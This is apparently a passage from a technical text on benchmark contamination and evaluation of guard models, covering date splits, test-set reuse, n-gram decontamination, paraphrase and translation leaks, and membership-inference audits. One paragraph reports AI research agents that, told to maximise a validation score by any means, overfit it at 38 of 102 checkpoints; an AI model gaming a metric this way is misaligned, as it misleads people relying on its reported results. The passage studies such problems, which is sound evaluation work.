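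LODO still helps compare a new method with existing systems, because it makes it easier to predict which system any unequal exposure would favor. Fomin compared the Llama classifier, trained without the dataset in question, with released guards that may have trained on it. At similar false alarm rates (3.7% and 3.0%), the classifier caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, and Llama Guard caught 28.9%. If Llama Guard had seen some of these datasets, its true disadvantage would be even larger. Llama Guard did better on plainly harmful requests, 97.4% to 64.7%, and exposure could explain part of that lead. Fomin attributes the lead to Llama Guard's specific training on such requests.

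### Splitting by date

A split by date can work even for closed systems if their developers disclose when the training data ends. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TimesX, a forecasting benchmark built on this principle. It contains 190 weekly or daily series, such as search trends, commodity prices and exchange rates, along with descriptions of related events. Systems receive 96 past values and predict the next 12.

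To apply the cutoff, Liu and colleagues looked up when each model's knowledge ends. The latest date in their main comparison was June 2024, so they scored only forecasts that begin on or after 1 July 2024. To keep later information from the models, they gave them no web access and supplied each forecast with up to ten recent events, all announced before the first day to be predicted. But the recorded dates can be wrong. In a manual check of 50 events, two were dated too late and one too early. An event dated too early could reveal something about the period to be forecast.

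Liu and colleagues then tested whether the cutoff made any difference by comparing errors on 120 search-trend series before and after June 2024. An error of 1 matches a simple forecast that repeats the last season, and lower is better.

| Model | Type | Error before June 2024 | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 |
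| TimesFM-2.5 | Forecasting model | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Forecasting model | 0.691 | 0.696 |

After the cutoff, the language models' errors rose by more than 12% and the forecasting models' by less than 2%. According to Liu and colleagues, the published descriptions of the forecasting models' training data rule out exposure in both periods, so these models serve as a control. If the later period had simply been harder to predict, their errors should have risen as well. The difference is large enough that Gemini, which beats TimesFM before the cutoff, loses to it afterwards.

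This is fairly strong evidence that the language models had an unfair advantage on the older data, but it does not show that they had memorised the series. A model trained on text about the second half of 2023 may have learned which products sold well, and this could help it predict search trends for that period. That is also leakage in a forecasting test. However, after the cutoff a language model also lacks recent background information that a forecaster could legitimately use, which may explain some of the increase in error.

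A shared start date can create a milder version of the same problem. GPT-4o's knowledge ends in October 2023, so on 1 July 2024 it was about eight months out of date, while Gemini-2.0-Flash was almost current. Neither had seen the answers, but Gemini had more recent background knowledge. This gap does not seem to have mattered much here, since GPT-4o's error over the whole benchmark was slightly lower, at 0.643 against 0.650.

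Another problem is that a test period that falls after one model's training cutoff may fall before a newer model's. GPT-5's knowledge extends to September 2024 and Gemini-2.5-Flash's to January 2025, so Liu and colleagues had to discard the 2024 forecasts when they tested these models. They plan to extend TimesX every three months, at a cost of about $0.70 per series, or some $130 for all 190. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because series that are updated infrequently take years to build up enough new data. The team left out monthly series because only about 13 values were available after the cutoff. A benchmark recent enough to avoid leakage may be too short to distinguish between good systems.

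### How repeated use wears out a test set

All four kinds of split keep the test items out of training, but they do not stop developers from learning about those items through the scores. Suppose developers test 30 versions of a system on the same 1,000 items, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. If the versions made independent errors, the best would score about 82.6% on average by luck. Keeping the test set private does not prevent this, because the developers need only the scores to pick the best version.

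The best-known evidence on how much this matters in practice is reassuring. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, but accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided the drop into three parts:

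drop = effect of adapting to the old test set + difference in difficulty + chance

The new test sets were large enough to rule out chance as the main cause of the drop in accuracy. It is impossible to tell from a single model whether the rest of the drop came from researchers gradually adapting their models to the old test set or from harder new images. But if adaptation were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, and they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much older one from 88.5% to 77.5%. The ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could restore the original ImageNet scores by selecting only the easiest ones. This is consistent with the study of machine learning competitions by Roelofs and colleagues from the same year.

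More recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five image and text benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, such as different learning rates, and chose the best once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small paraphrase benchmark. On CIFAR-10 both methods picked the same settings in almost half the runs, so choosing on the test set often made no difference.

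The rankings stayed almost the same when every model was tuned on the test set, but they could change if only one was. On MRPC, DeBERTa scored 86.2% and RoBERTa 86.0% when Fregonara and colleagues tuned both on validation data. With tuning on the test set, RoBERTa reached 87.1%. A paper that tuned RoBERTa on the test set and DeBERTa on validation data would therefore report the wrong winner. This is a realistic risk, because researchers usually tune their own method much more than their baselines. The experiment also covers only one round of random search, whereas a research team uses its results to decide what to try next.

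Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that the older reassuring results may not carry over to benchmarks that score systems on many criteria. A popular explanation for those results is that researchers react mainly to clear improvements on the current record, so a leaderboard reveals little about its test items. When a benchmark has several criteria, there are many ways to be the best, so many more submissions reveal something about the test items. Allouah and Duchi prove that, with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to log k, the test set may have to grow with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

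They also showed that someone could exploit this on four real benchmarks for language models. They submitted thousands of systems that chose at random which of two models should answer each question, then combined them according to the feedback. When the feedback was only overall records, the combined system came first on the reused test data but not on fresh data in 48.5% of trials. When it included scores on separate tasks, this happened in 95.2% of trials. Nobody develops a guard model this way, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary work runs into the problem. But guard papers usually report a separate score for each of several datasets, which is the more detailed kind of feedback.

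AI systems that do research can test far more versions than people can, which could make them overfit a test set faster. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks while repeatedly checking their scores on validation data. They then summarised each agent's strategy in a prompt of at most 32 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and gave it to a fresh agent that could not see the validation data. The fresh agent largely matched the original agent's performance. Such a short prompt can hold so little information that the strategies cannot have depended much on quirks of the validation items.

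The results were very different when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used. The damage from reusing a test set seems to depend less on how often developers consult it than on what they can see of it and what they are trying to achieve.

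Bertran and colleagues also tried telling agents only whether each new model beat the previous best. These agents did at least as well as those that saw exact scores, and the restriction makes it possible to calculate how much less reliable the test set has become through reuse. With 5,000 validation items and at most 50 attempts, the margin of error is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points by the seventh. A team that counts its attempts could report such a margin with its score.

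## What can a search of the training data for test items show?

Holding data out protects a test only if its items have not entered the training data by another route, such as a public collection that quotes them. Developers with access to their training data can check for this by searching it for runs of words that also appear in the test items. A long match is good evidence of exposure, but finding no matches is much weaker evidence of no exposure, because the result depends on the search settings and on how much of the data was searched.

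### How an overlap search works

The details vary, but most searches follow the same steps.

1. Normalise all texts, for example by removing punctuation and capital letters, so that trivial differences do not hide a match.
2. Cut each test item into runs of n consecutive words, known as n-grams. An item of w words has w − n + 1 of them.
3. Build an index of the runs in the training data, so that a computer can look them up quickly. Many teams index the benchmark instead, because it is much smaller, and check each training text against it.
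4. Calculate the item's containment, which is the share of its runs that appear in a training text.
5. Flag the item if its containment reaches a chosen threshold.
6. Remove the matching texts before training or, if the model already exists, rescore it without the flagged items.

Suppose a benchmark for guard models contains the prompt "Explain how to get past the age check on a website without showing any identification." Its 15 words contain 13 runs of three consecutive words, 11 of five and 3 of thirteen. The table shows how many of these runs appear in each of five possible training texts.

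| Training text | 3-word runs (of 13) | 5-word runs (of 11) | 13-word runs (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt after "Hi! Please" | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| The same prompt with "site" instead of "website" | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| "What's a good way around a site's age verification if I don't want to hand over ID?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Erkläre, wie man die Alterskontrolle einer Website umgeht, ohne sich auszuweisen." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
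| "Explain how to get past the age of forty without showing any wrinkles." | 6 | 3 | 0 |

With three-word runs and a threshold of 50%, the search flags both copies but not the question about wrinkles. At a threshold of 40%, it would flag that question too. Thirteen-word runs produce no false alarms, but changing one word in the middle of the prompt is enough to make the search miss the copy. The search misses the paraphrase and the German translation at every setting, because their containment is zero and lowering the threshold does not help. Yet training a guard on either of them, with its label, exposes it to the substance of the test item.

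### What "0% overlap" depends on

Four reports show how much the settings differ. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes training AI agents to carry out tasks through a computer's command line. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a small language model for robots and cars. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models, and *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of filtering web pages for training.

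| Report | Length of runs | Rule for a match | Data searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TMAX* | 13 words | One shared run | Descriptions of the new training tasks | 0% of training tasks |
| *IronLLM* | 5 words | Weighted score for question and answer | Pretraining data, plus a search by meaning of the fine-tuning data | Small score changes after removal |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8 words | Weighted score, stricter for short items | All training data | At most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data |
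| *FLUX* | Not stated | Not stated | 62 million web documents | 243 documents |

In *TMAX*, Ivison and colleagues report 0% overlap between their 13,565 training tasks and two versions of the benchmark Terminal-Bench. They call longer runs of matching words "a stricter test with fewer spurious matches". Longer runs do reduce false matches, but they also miss more real copies. Thirteen words is a common length. OpenAI used it for GPT-3, and NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the manual for one search tool, gives it as the default maximum. The *TMAX* search covered only the descriptions of the new tasks. The team trained its agents from existing Qwen models, and the 0% figure would not reflect any benchmark tasks in those models' original training data.

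The weighted scores in the other reports reduce false alarms by counting rare runs more than common ones, so that "explain how to get past" matters less than a phrase few people would write. IronLLM's developers combine the weighted overlap of the question with that of the answer:

contamination score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

They count an item as contaminated if this score is at least 0.8 or the answer overlap is at least 0.5, and settle borderline cases by hand. A training text with an exact copy of the question but no answer scores 0.75, just below the automatic limit. That limit may be reasonable for a mathematics problem, where the answer is much of what a model could memorise, but it is less reasonable for a guard benchmark like Gadzi Język, where the question alone reveals the label.

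A percentage can also mislead if it is a share of the wrong total. Gowtham and colleagues describe their 243 documents, about 0.0004% of the total, as negligible. But those documents contained 517 test items, including 322 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 test questions, or roughly 2% of that exam. FLUX beats a rival dataset on MMLU by only 0.16 points. If the team had left the documents in, a seven-point gain on the affected questions would have been enough to produce that lead. The team removed them, so this is no reason to doubt the result, but the share of a test's items found in the training data is more useful for interpreting a score.

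FLUX also has a source of unequal exposure that a search for test items cannot find. Its developers trained one of their filters to favor web pages that resemble questions from the training splits of nine benchmarks, then compared FLUX with other datasets on the same nine. The selected pages can prepare a model for these benchmarks even if they contain no test items.

A team that searches for test items can still miss exact copies. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, use a standard decontamination procedure. Spiesberger and colleagues nevertheless found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error. A claim of zero overlap should therefore include the datasets searched, the length of the runs and the threshold.

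### Paraphrases and translations

Rewording a test item can hide it from these searches. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model rewrite test items until an overlap search no longer matched them. In one mathematics problem, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and the solution stayed the same, but a search for ten-word runs found no match. The same kind of search wrongly matched two different algebra questions because both offered the answers "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True" in the same order.

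They then trained Llama 2 models on reworded MMLU questions, and the 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 45.3 to 88.5. This is close to a worst case, since the models went through the reworded test 16 times and ordinary training data would rarely contain every item. Still, a search can miss exposure that almost doubles a score.

Rewording can also happen by accident. The same researchers found rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, in a training dataset that GPT-3.5 had generated. Models that have seen a benchmark may reproduce its problems in new words when asked for training examples. This makes the *TMAX* result harder to interpret, because Gemini wrote all of the *TMAX* training tasks. There is no evidence that Gemini copied from Terminal-Bench, but a search for thirteen-word runs would probably miss reworded copies.

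To measure how much standard methods miss, Spiesberger and colleagues applied procedures published by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team to the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data. No single procedure removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates of CodeForces programming-contest problems, or more than 0.3% of the duplicates of MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. All the procedures together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

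Searching by meaning catches more. A model turns each text into a vector, the computer retrieves the training texts whose vectors are closest to a test item's, and a language model or a person decides whether any of them is the same problem. IronLLM's developers did this only for their fine-tuning data, and the amount of computing required is a likely reason. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end chips to convert 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) offers a compromise, a search tool for very large datasets that accepts similar words in place of identical ones. The paper lists 36 benchmark items that only this looser search flagged, and manual checks confirmed contamination in several of them.

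Translated test items are harder to find because they share almost no words with the originals. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four language models on English training questions plus varying amounts of the MMLU test in Arabic, then gave them the original English test.

| Model | English MMLU accuracy with no Arabic test items | With all of them |
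|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Accuracy rose with every increase in exposure for all four models, and checks for memorised English text mostly failed to detect the exposure. Some of the gain may have come from practice on more multiple-choice questions, since the experiment had no comparison group trained on Arabic questions from elsewhere. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may partly have learned how to answer in the right format. Results were mixed on a second benchmark, in which models find answers in a given passage.

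Developers who translate their own training data can avoid part of the problem by searching it before they translate. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a dataset machine-translated across 36 languages, reports an experiment in which benchmark matches were removed from the English source texts. Models trained with and without this step scored about the same, and the dataset was released without it. A later user who searches the translated texts for English test items will find very little.

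### The HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit

Oblakov and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they searched for overlap with test sets while assembling the training data for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a guard model. They compared candidate texts with four test sets, including Aegis-2.0, using runs of three words. An earlier rule based on runs of four characters had removed 92 to 96% of the candidates, so they replaced it. Some stages of the final process dropped any text with more than 50% overlap. But the stage that supplied most of the data dropped only exact copies of messages at least 40 characters long and marked near matches for review, because a stricter rule had removed too many harmless Russian texts on the same topics as the tests.

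After training, the team searched all 736,803 texts in the training data again, this time for items from almost every benchmark on which it reports scores. It first ran a positive control, planting real test items in the data to check that the search would find them. Full copies reached a containment of 100%, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off still reached at least 70%, so a low result is unlikely to mean the search was broken. However, the team did not plant reworded or translated items, so it did not test whether the search would find those.

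The search found substantial overlap with four test sets. Recall is the only measure for the two sets that consist entirely of attacks.

| Test set | Items that overlap the training data | Score after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | At least 27.1% | Recall changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | At least 21.3% | F1 falls from 0.823 to 0.809 at the strictest cut |
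| S-Eval attacks | At least 10.0% | Recall falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | At least 3.2% | F1 changes by 0.017 |

The Russian injection set overlapped with the training data because the team had used the repository behind it as a source. The training data also contained word-for-word copies of public jailbreak templates from one category of S-Eval, a benchmark of attacks on language models. The Aegis-2.0 figure is more worrying for anyone who relies on decontamination, because Aegis-2.0 was one of the four sets the team had tried to keep out, and 176 substantial prompts still matched exactly.

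These figures are minimums, because a search for matching words cannot connect a scrambled text to its original. About 47,000 of the training texts are scrambled versions of other texts, for example with Russian words written in Latin letters or typed on the wrong keyboard layout. The originals include some items from the Russian injection repository.

The English injection set shows how much the search can miss. The set is a translation of the Russian set, so the guard has trained on Russian versions of about 1,200 of its attacks. Yet the search found an overlap of 0.07%, or about three items. Oblakov and colleagues warn that this low overlap does not make the English set independent of the training data.

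HiveTraceGuard-Pro catches 99.9% of the attacks in Russian but 88% of the same attacks in English, where the best rival catches 90%. The guard may have seen the Russian wording in training, or it may just have trained on more Russian than English.

### Why small changes after removal are weak reassurance

The scores in the table barely change when Oblakov and colleagues remove the overlapping items, but the team does not take this as proof that contamination did no harm. On the Russian injection set, the score could hardly have changed. The guard missed only four items, so its recall was already 0.999, and removing a quarter of the items could not raise it by even 0.001. The team concludes that the score is not an independent estimate of how well the guard handles new attacks.

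Rescoring has a more general weakness. For a score that is an average over items:

score on all items − score on the rest = share flagged × (accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on the rest)

The difference in accuracy between flagged items and the rest depends on exposure, but also on whether the flagged items were already easier or harder. Suppose a search flags 10% of the items, and a model would have got 60% of these right without exposure, compared with 80% of the rest. If exposure raises its accuracy on the flagged items to 80%, removing them leaves the score at 80%, even though exposure has inflated it by two points.

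IronLLM's results show that difficulty or chance can affect scores as much as exposure does. When its developers removed contaminated items, the model's score fell by 1.7 points on GSM8K but rose by 2.3 on MBPP. Exposure is unlikely to have made the model worse at the MBPP problems it had seen, so those problems were probably harder than the rest, or the change was due to chance. The developers conclude that contamination had little effect on their results. That may be right, but the scores are also consistent with a larger effect hidden by differences in difficulty.

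Removing items can also change what a benchmark tests. To clean S-Eval, Oblakov and colleagues removed a whole category of 1,000 jailbreaks, on which the guard's recall was 0.996. The score on the remaining 9,000 attacks is lower partly because the guard did well on the removed category. It may have done well because it had seen those attacks in training, because they are easy to recognise, or both. Rescoring also leaves in every item the search missed, and any improvement on some items that came from training on others.

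### A test set used only once

Oblakov and colleagues also set aside a fourth test set before development began and used it once, after the model was final. The other three had influenced which versions of the guard they kept, and they had not recorded how often they consulted those sets. The reserved set contains 156 Russian dialogues in which a user tries to manipulate a chatbot. According to independent labels, 85 of the chatbot's replies are harmful and 71 are safe.

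| Replies from | False alarms on safe replies | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian development set | 4.3% | 18.0% |
| Aegis-2.0 (development) | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Reserved set | 56.3% | 22.4% |

The guard raised a false alarm on 40 of the 71 safe replies. With so few replies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 67%, but even 45% is far above both development results. Anyone who deployed the guard because of the 4.3% figure could have had many more false alarms than they expected.

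The change of content between the development sets and the reserved set probably explains most of the gap. Oblakov and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to tuning the guard to the development sets, because the reserved set contains a different kind of text. Many of its safe replies continue a role-play that the user started as a jailbreak, and they look suspicious because they stay in character, even though they give no harmful information. The tuning experiments described earlier also suggest that choosing a model by its test score usually adds a point or two, not fifty. A cleaner estimate of selection bias would require splitting one pool of dialogues at random, using half for development and half for a single final test.

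Reserving a set does not guarantee that the model never saw its items. The team tried to remove items matching the reserved set while building the training data, but did not check for them again after training. The same kind of removal had left a 21.3% overlap with Aegis-2.0, so the reserved set may also overlap with the training data by an unknown amount. Any remaining overlap did not prevent the false alarms.

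### Who gets searched

In their main comparison, Oblakov and colleagues mark overlap for only two of the fifteen guards, their own and Nvidia's Nemotron guard. They flag Nemotron's known overlap with Aegis-2.0 but don't adjust its scores. The other thirteen guards are unmarked only because nobody searched their training data. A reader who relied on the marks alone would conclude that the two guards with the best-known training data were the most contaminated, which gives developers a reason not to publish such checks.

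The team acknowledges that it has no decontaminated scores for its competitors. It could have partly addressed this by scoring all fifteen guards on only the items that did not match HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data. This would have removed the known part of its own guard's advantage and made a win stronger evidence.

Another partial remedy is to leave out test sets that the team built itself, and the team did report that result. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third among 35 guards on a combined score over nineteen groups of benchmarks, three of which the team assembled and used during development. On the sixteen public groups alone, it ranks fifth. Some of those groups still overlap its training data. Because that data is private, outsiders cannot repeat the search with longer or shorter matching runs, or look for translated test items.

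## What can be inferred about a baseline whose training data is secret?

Researchers who cannot search a system's training data can still look for traces of it in the system's behaviour. A model that trained on a test item may assign unusually high probability to its wording, reproduce it from memory, or solve it more reliably than a slightly different item. Tests for such traces fall into four main families.

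| Test | Sign of exposure | Access needed | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The model finds the item unusually predictable | Usually token probabilities | Mistakes plain text for familiar text |
| Ordering test | The published order of items is likelier than shuffled orders | Token probabilities | Misses items the model saw in another order |
| Altered-item test | Scores or probabilities fall when items change | Scores, or token probabilities in some versions | The altered items may simply be harder |
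| Reproduction test | The model writes out test items that nobody showed it | Text output | Finding nothing means little |

Token probabilities are the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next word fragment. Anyone can compute them for a model with public weights, but not every commercial service provides them.

### Membership inference

Training on a text usually makes it more predictable to the model, so membership inference uses high token probabilities as a sign that the text was in the training data. Simple or repetitive text is also predictable, and most methods try to correct for this. One of the simplest, Zlib, compares the probability the model assigns to a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

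Early evaluations often took the seen texts from before a model's training cutoff and the unseen texts from after it. As Braun points out, a classifier can tell such groups apart by topic and style without using the model. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test on OLMo 2, a model family with public training data. They matched seen and unseen texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A classifier using only the words then had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

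The best of 18 membership inference methods reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it rated a seen text as more familiar than an unseen one about two times in three. Zlib did as well as any other method. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the seen and unseen texts, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, so an auditor without a well-matched comparison group could get almost any result.

Zlib's average AUC was 0.59 for texts from the first stage of OLMo 2's training, 0.78 for the middle stage and 0.67 for the last. Shi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the kind of text in each stage. Curated mathematics problems, from the middle stage, were much easier to detect than other texts. The low figure for the first stage therefore doesn't show how much later training makes earlier texts harder to detect.

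Contamination is harder to detect with less access to a model. Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared methods that need no access to a model's internals, and all of them had AUCs of about 0.5, roughly the level of chance. Access to the internals does not necessarily solve the problem. Braun looked for traces of contamination in models' internal activations and found no reliable ones, even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items.

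### What a detector's error rates imply

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, developed a detector for code benchmarks that uses more than token probabilities. They fine-tune a stand-in model on part of a benchmark, so they know which problems it has seen, and train a classifier to distinguish its answers to those problems from its answers to the rest. The classifier uses how closely the generated programs resemble the reference solution, how predictable they are to the model that generated them, and whether they pass the benchmark's tests. They then apply the classifier to the model under suspicion.

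When the stand-in was the same model as the target, the detector's average precision on four models was between 0.82 and 0.92 and its average recall between 0.83 and 0.89. With a different model as the stand-in, precision fell to 0.73–0.81 and recall to 0.68–0.77. Zhao and colleagues warn that they exposed the target models to the data through direct fine-tuning, which may leave stronger traces than a few copies in a huge pretraining dataset.

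They repeated the experiment on StarCoder-3B after checking its pretraining data and finding no sign of the benchmarks. Precision was 0.67 and recall 0.65, even though the stand-in was again the same model. Half the items in each test set were seen and half unseen, so these averages imply an approximate false alarm rate:

1. Out of 100 seen items, the detector flags 65.
2. If 67% of all flags are right, there are about 65 ÷ 0.67 = 97 flags in total.
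3. The other 32 flags must fall on the 100 unseen items, so the false alarm rate is about 32%.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a baseline has seen a given item. Among 1,000 such items, 300 would be seen and 700 unseen. The detector would label 105 of the seen items and 476 of the unseen ones as clean.

chance that an item passed as clean was seen = 105 ÷ (105 + 476) ≈ 18%

A clean result therefore lowers the suspicion only from 30% to 18%. A flag raises it to about 47%, because the 195 correct flags would come with 224 false ones. Neither result would justify a firm claim about a single item.

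Zhao and colleagues also tested the detector on real leaks. An earlier search had found 108 problems from the APPS benchmark in the training data of StarCoder-7B, and the detector caught 65% to 69% of them, depending on the stand-in. False alarms are harder to estimate in this test because the other APPS problems may also have been in the training data.

### When a clean audit means something

A weak signal about each item can add up over a whole benchmark. An auditor can compare the average familiarity score of the suspect items with that of similar items that the model cannot have seen. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of exposed items that such an audit would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate:

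smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items and e measures how well the detector separates seen items from unseen ones. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. An AUC of 0.68, the best in OLMo-Detect, corresponds to an e of about 0.66 if both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. At that e, with 1,000 items and plenty of clean items for comparison, the smallest detectable share of seen items would be about 12%.

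In the worked example at the start, a method that had memorised 10% of a 1,000-item benchmark outscored a better baseline. By the same approximation, this audit would miss that leak about a third of the time, so an audit can find nothing even when contamination has reversed the ranking.

These figures are rough. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose the size of an audit, it failed in all nine settings that had passed their validity checks. Simulating the planned audit worked better. They also derived a guaranteed minimum for the share of exposed items, but it was too loose to be useful at realistic audit sizes.

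In one cited study of 25 models, only 201 of 335 audit outcomes (60%) were correct. A paper that reports "no evidence of contamination" should therefore state how large a leak its audit could have detected. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether the audit found nothing because the benchmark was clean or because the audit was too weak to detect a leak.

### The ordering test

Oren and colleagues devised a test that avoids having to find comparable unseen items. For many benchmarks the order of the items is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not prefer the published order to any other. A model that has memorised the file may find each item more predictable after the one that precedes it there. The auditor computes the probability of the items in their published order, does the same for many random shuffles, and calculates:

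p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

If the order is arbitrary, a low p-value is good evidence that the model was trained on the file. But some benchmarks are ordered in a pattern that a model can predict even if it was never trained on them. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) found this problem in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* when they tested four models on three sets of questions about medical images, using 10,000 shuffles.

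Two of the 12 model–benchmark pairs had p-values below 0.01, a possible sign that the model recognised the benchmark's order. Both involved PathVQA, with p-values of 0.0020 for LLaVA-OneVision and 0.0016 for BLIP-2. BLIP-2 is an older general-purpose model with no documented training on medical questions, so Xu, Wu and Ryu concluded that the signal came from the benchmark itself, which groups questions by source slide.

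For the other pair, Qwen2.5-VL and SLAKE-En, the p-value was 0.0005 because only four of the 10,000 shuffles were at least as probable as the published order. BLIP-2 and a second outside model had unremarkable p-values on that benchmark, 0.31 and 0.97. The Qwen2.5-VL result also remained significant at the 5% level after a correction for all 27 tests in the study, so exposure is a plausible explanation.

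BLIP-2 also revealed a failure in one of the study's membership inference methods, which flags items that are much more familiar to one model than to the others. The method flagged about 24% of SLAKE-En's items for each of two models, which looked like serious contamination, but it also flagged 20% for BLIP-2. The models' probabilities were apparently on such different scales that comparing them meant little. Two of the models also had the same 25 most familiar items. Xu, Wu and Ryu first took this as a sign of shared training data, but withdrew that explanation when BLIP-2 showed a similar overlap.

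The ordering test can also miss serious leaks. Braun notes that it detects exposure to a dataset as a file, but not to paraphrases, reformatted items or items that appeared separately in the training data. Developers usually shuffle fine-tuning examples, so the test could miss even a leak as large as Baszta's exposure to PL-Guard.

### Comparing original and altered items

An auditor can test for memorisation by changing an item in a way that leaves its difficulty the same. A model that has learned the skill should do about as well on the changed item, while one that has memorised the original may do worse. This is the most practical test for a commercial moderation service that returns only labels or scores, because an auditor can reword prompts without changing how harmful they are.

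Some versions look at probabilities instead of scores. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) took multiple-choice questions with four options and computed the probability of each of the 24 orders of those options. They classed a question as leaked if the published order was the most probable. To test the method, they trained two models on 500 questions each and checked whether it could separate those questions from 500 others.

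| Times each model trained on the questions | Accuracy for Llama 2 | Accuracy for Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 | 88.6% | 96.6% |

The method works well once a model has trained on the questions several times, but many items in pretraining data may appear only once. When Ni and colleagues allowed for the possibility that someone had shuffled the options before training, the method's accuracy fell to about 50% for models that had trained on the questions once.

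Even without shuffled options, the test gave more false alarms than expected. If all 24 orders of the options were equally natural, an unseen question's published order would rank first about 4% of the time. But the precision and recall reported for Llama 2 after one round of training imply a false alarm rate of about 20%. The rate may be higher because some published orders are natural, such as numbers from smallest to largest, or because Llama 2 had already seen some of the questions.

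Xu and colleagues compared original items from mathematics benchmarks with versions that ChatGPT had paraphrased. They measured how much less predictable the paraphrases were to a model, separately for the training and test splits. A larger drop in predictability on the training split suggests that the model trained on that split. But a model that saw both splits can show equal drops on the two, just like a model that saw neither. The method is therefore better at detecting models that trained only on the training split than at ruling out exposure to the test split.

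A more recent comparison uses MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, and updates the tests to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on both the original and altered tasks.

| | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Altered tasks | 68.0% | 62.5% |
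| Drop (points) | 15.8 | 13.3 |

Qin and colleagues suggest that the agents have overfitted to familiar tasks. This is plausible, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Kimi still leads, and its margin shrinks only from 8.0 points to 5.5, so the results are more informative about both agents' absolute scores than about which agent is better.

A control could separate the two explanations. If an agent that predates DeepSWE lost much less on the altered tasks, difficulty would be an unlikely cause of the larger drops. Similarly, an auditor could reword ToxicChat prompts and check whether a moderation service loses more accuracy than a guard known not to have trained on the dataset. TimesX used this kind of control when it compared language models with forecasting models before and after a cutoff date.

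### Prompting a model to reproduce the test

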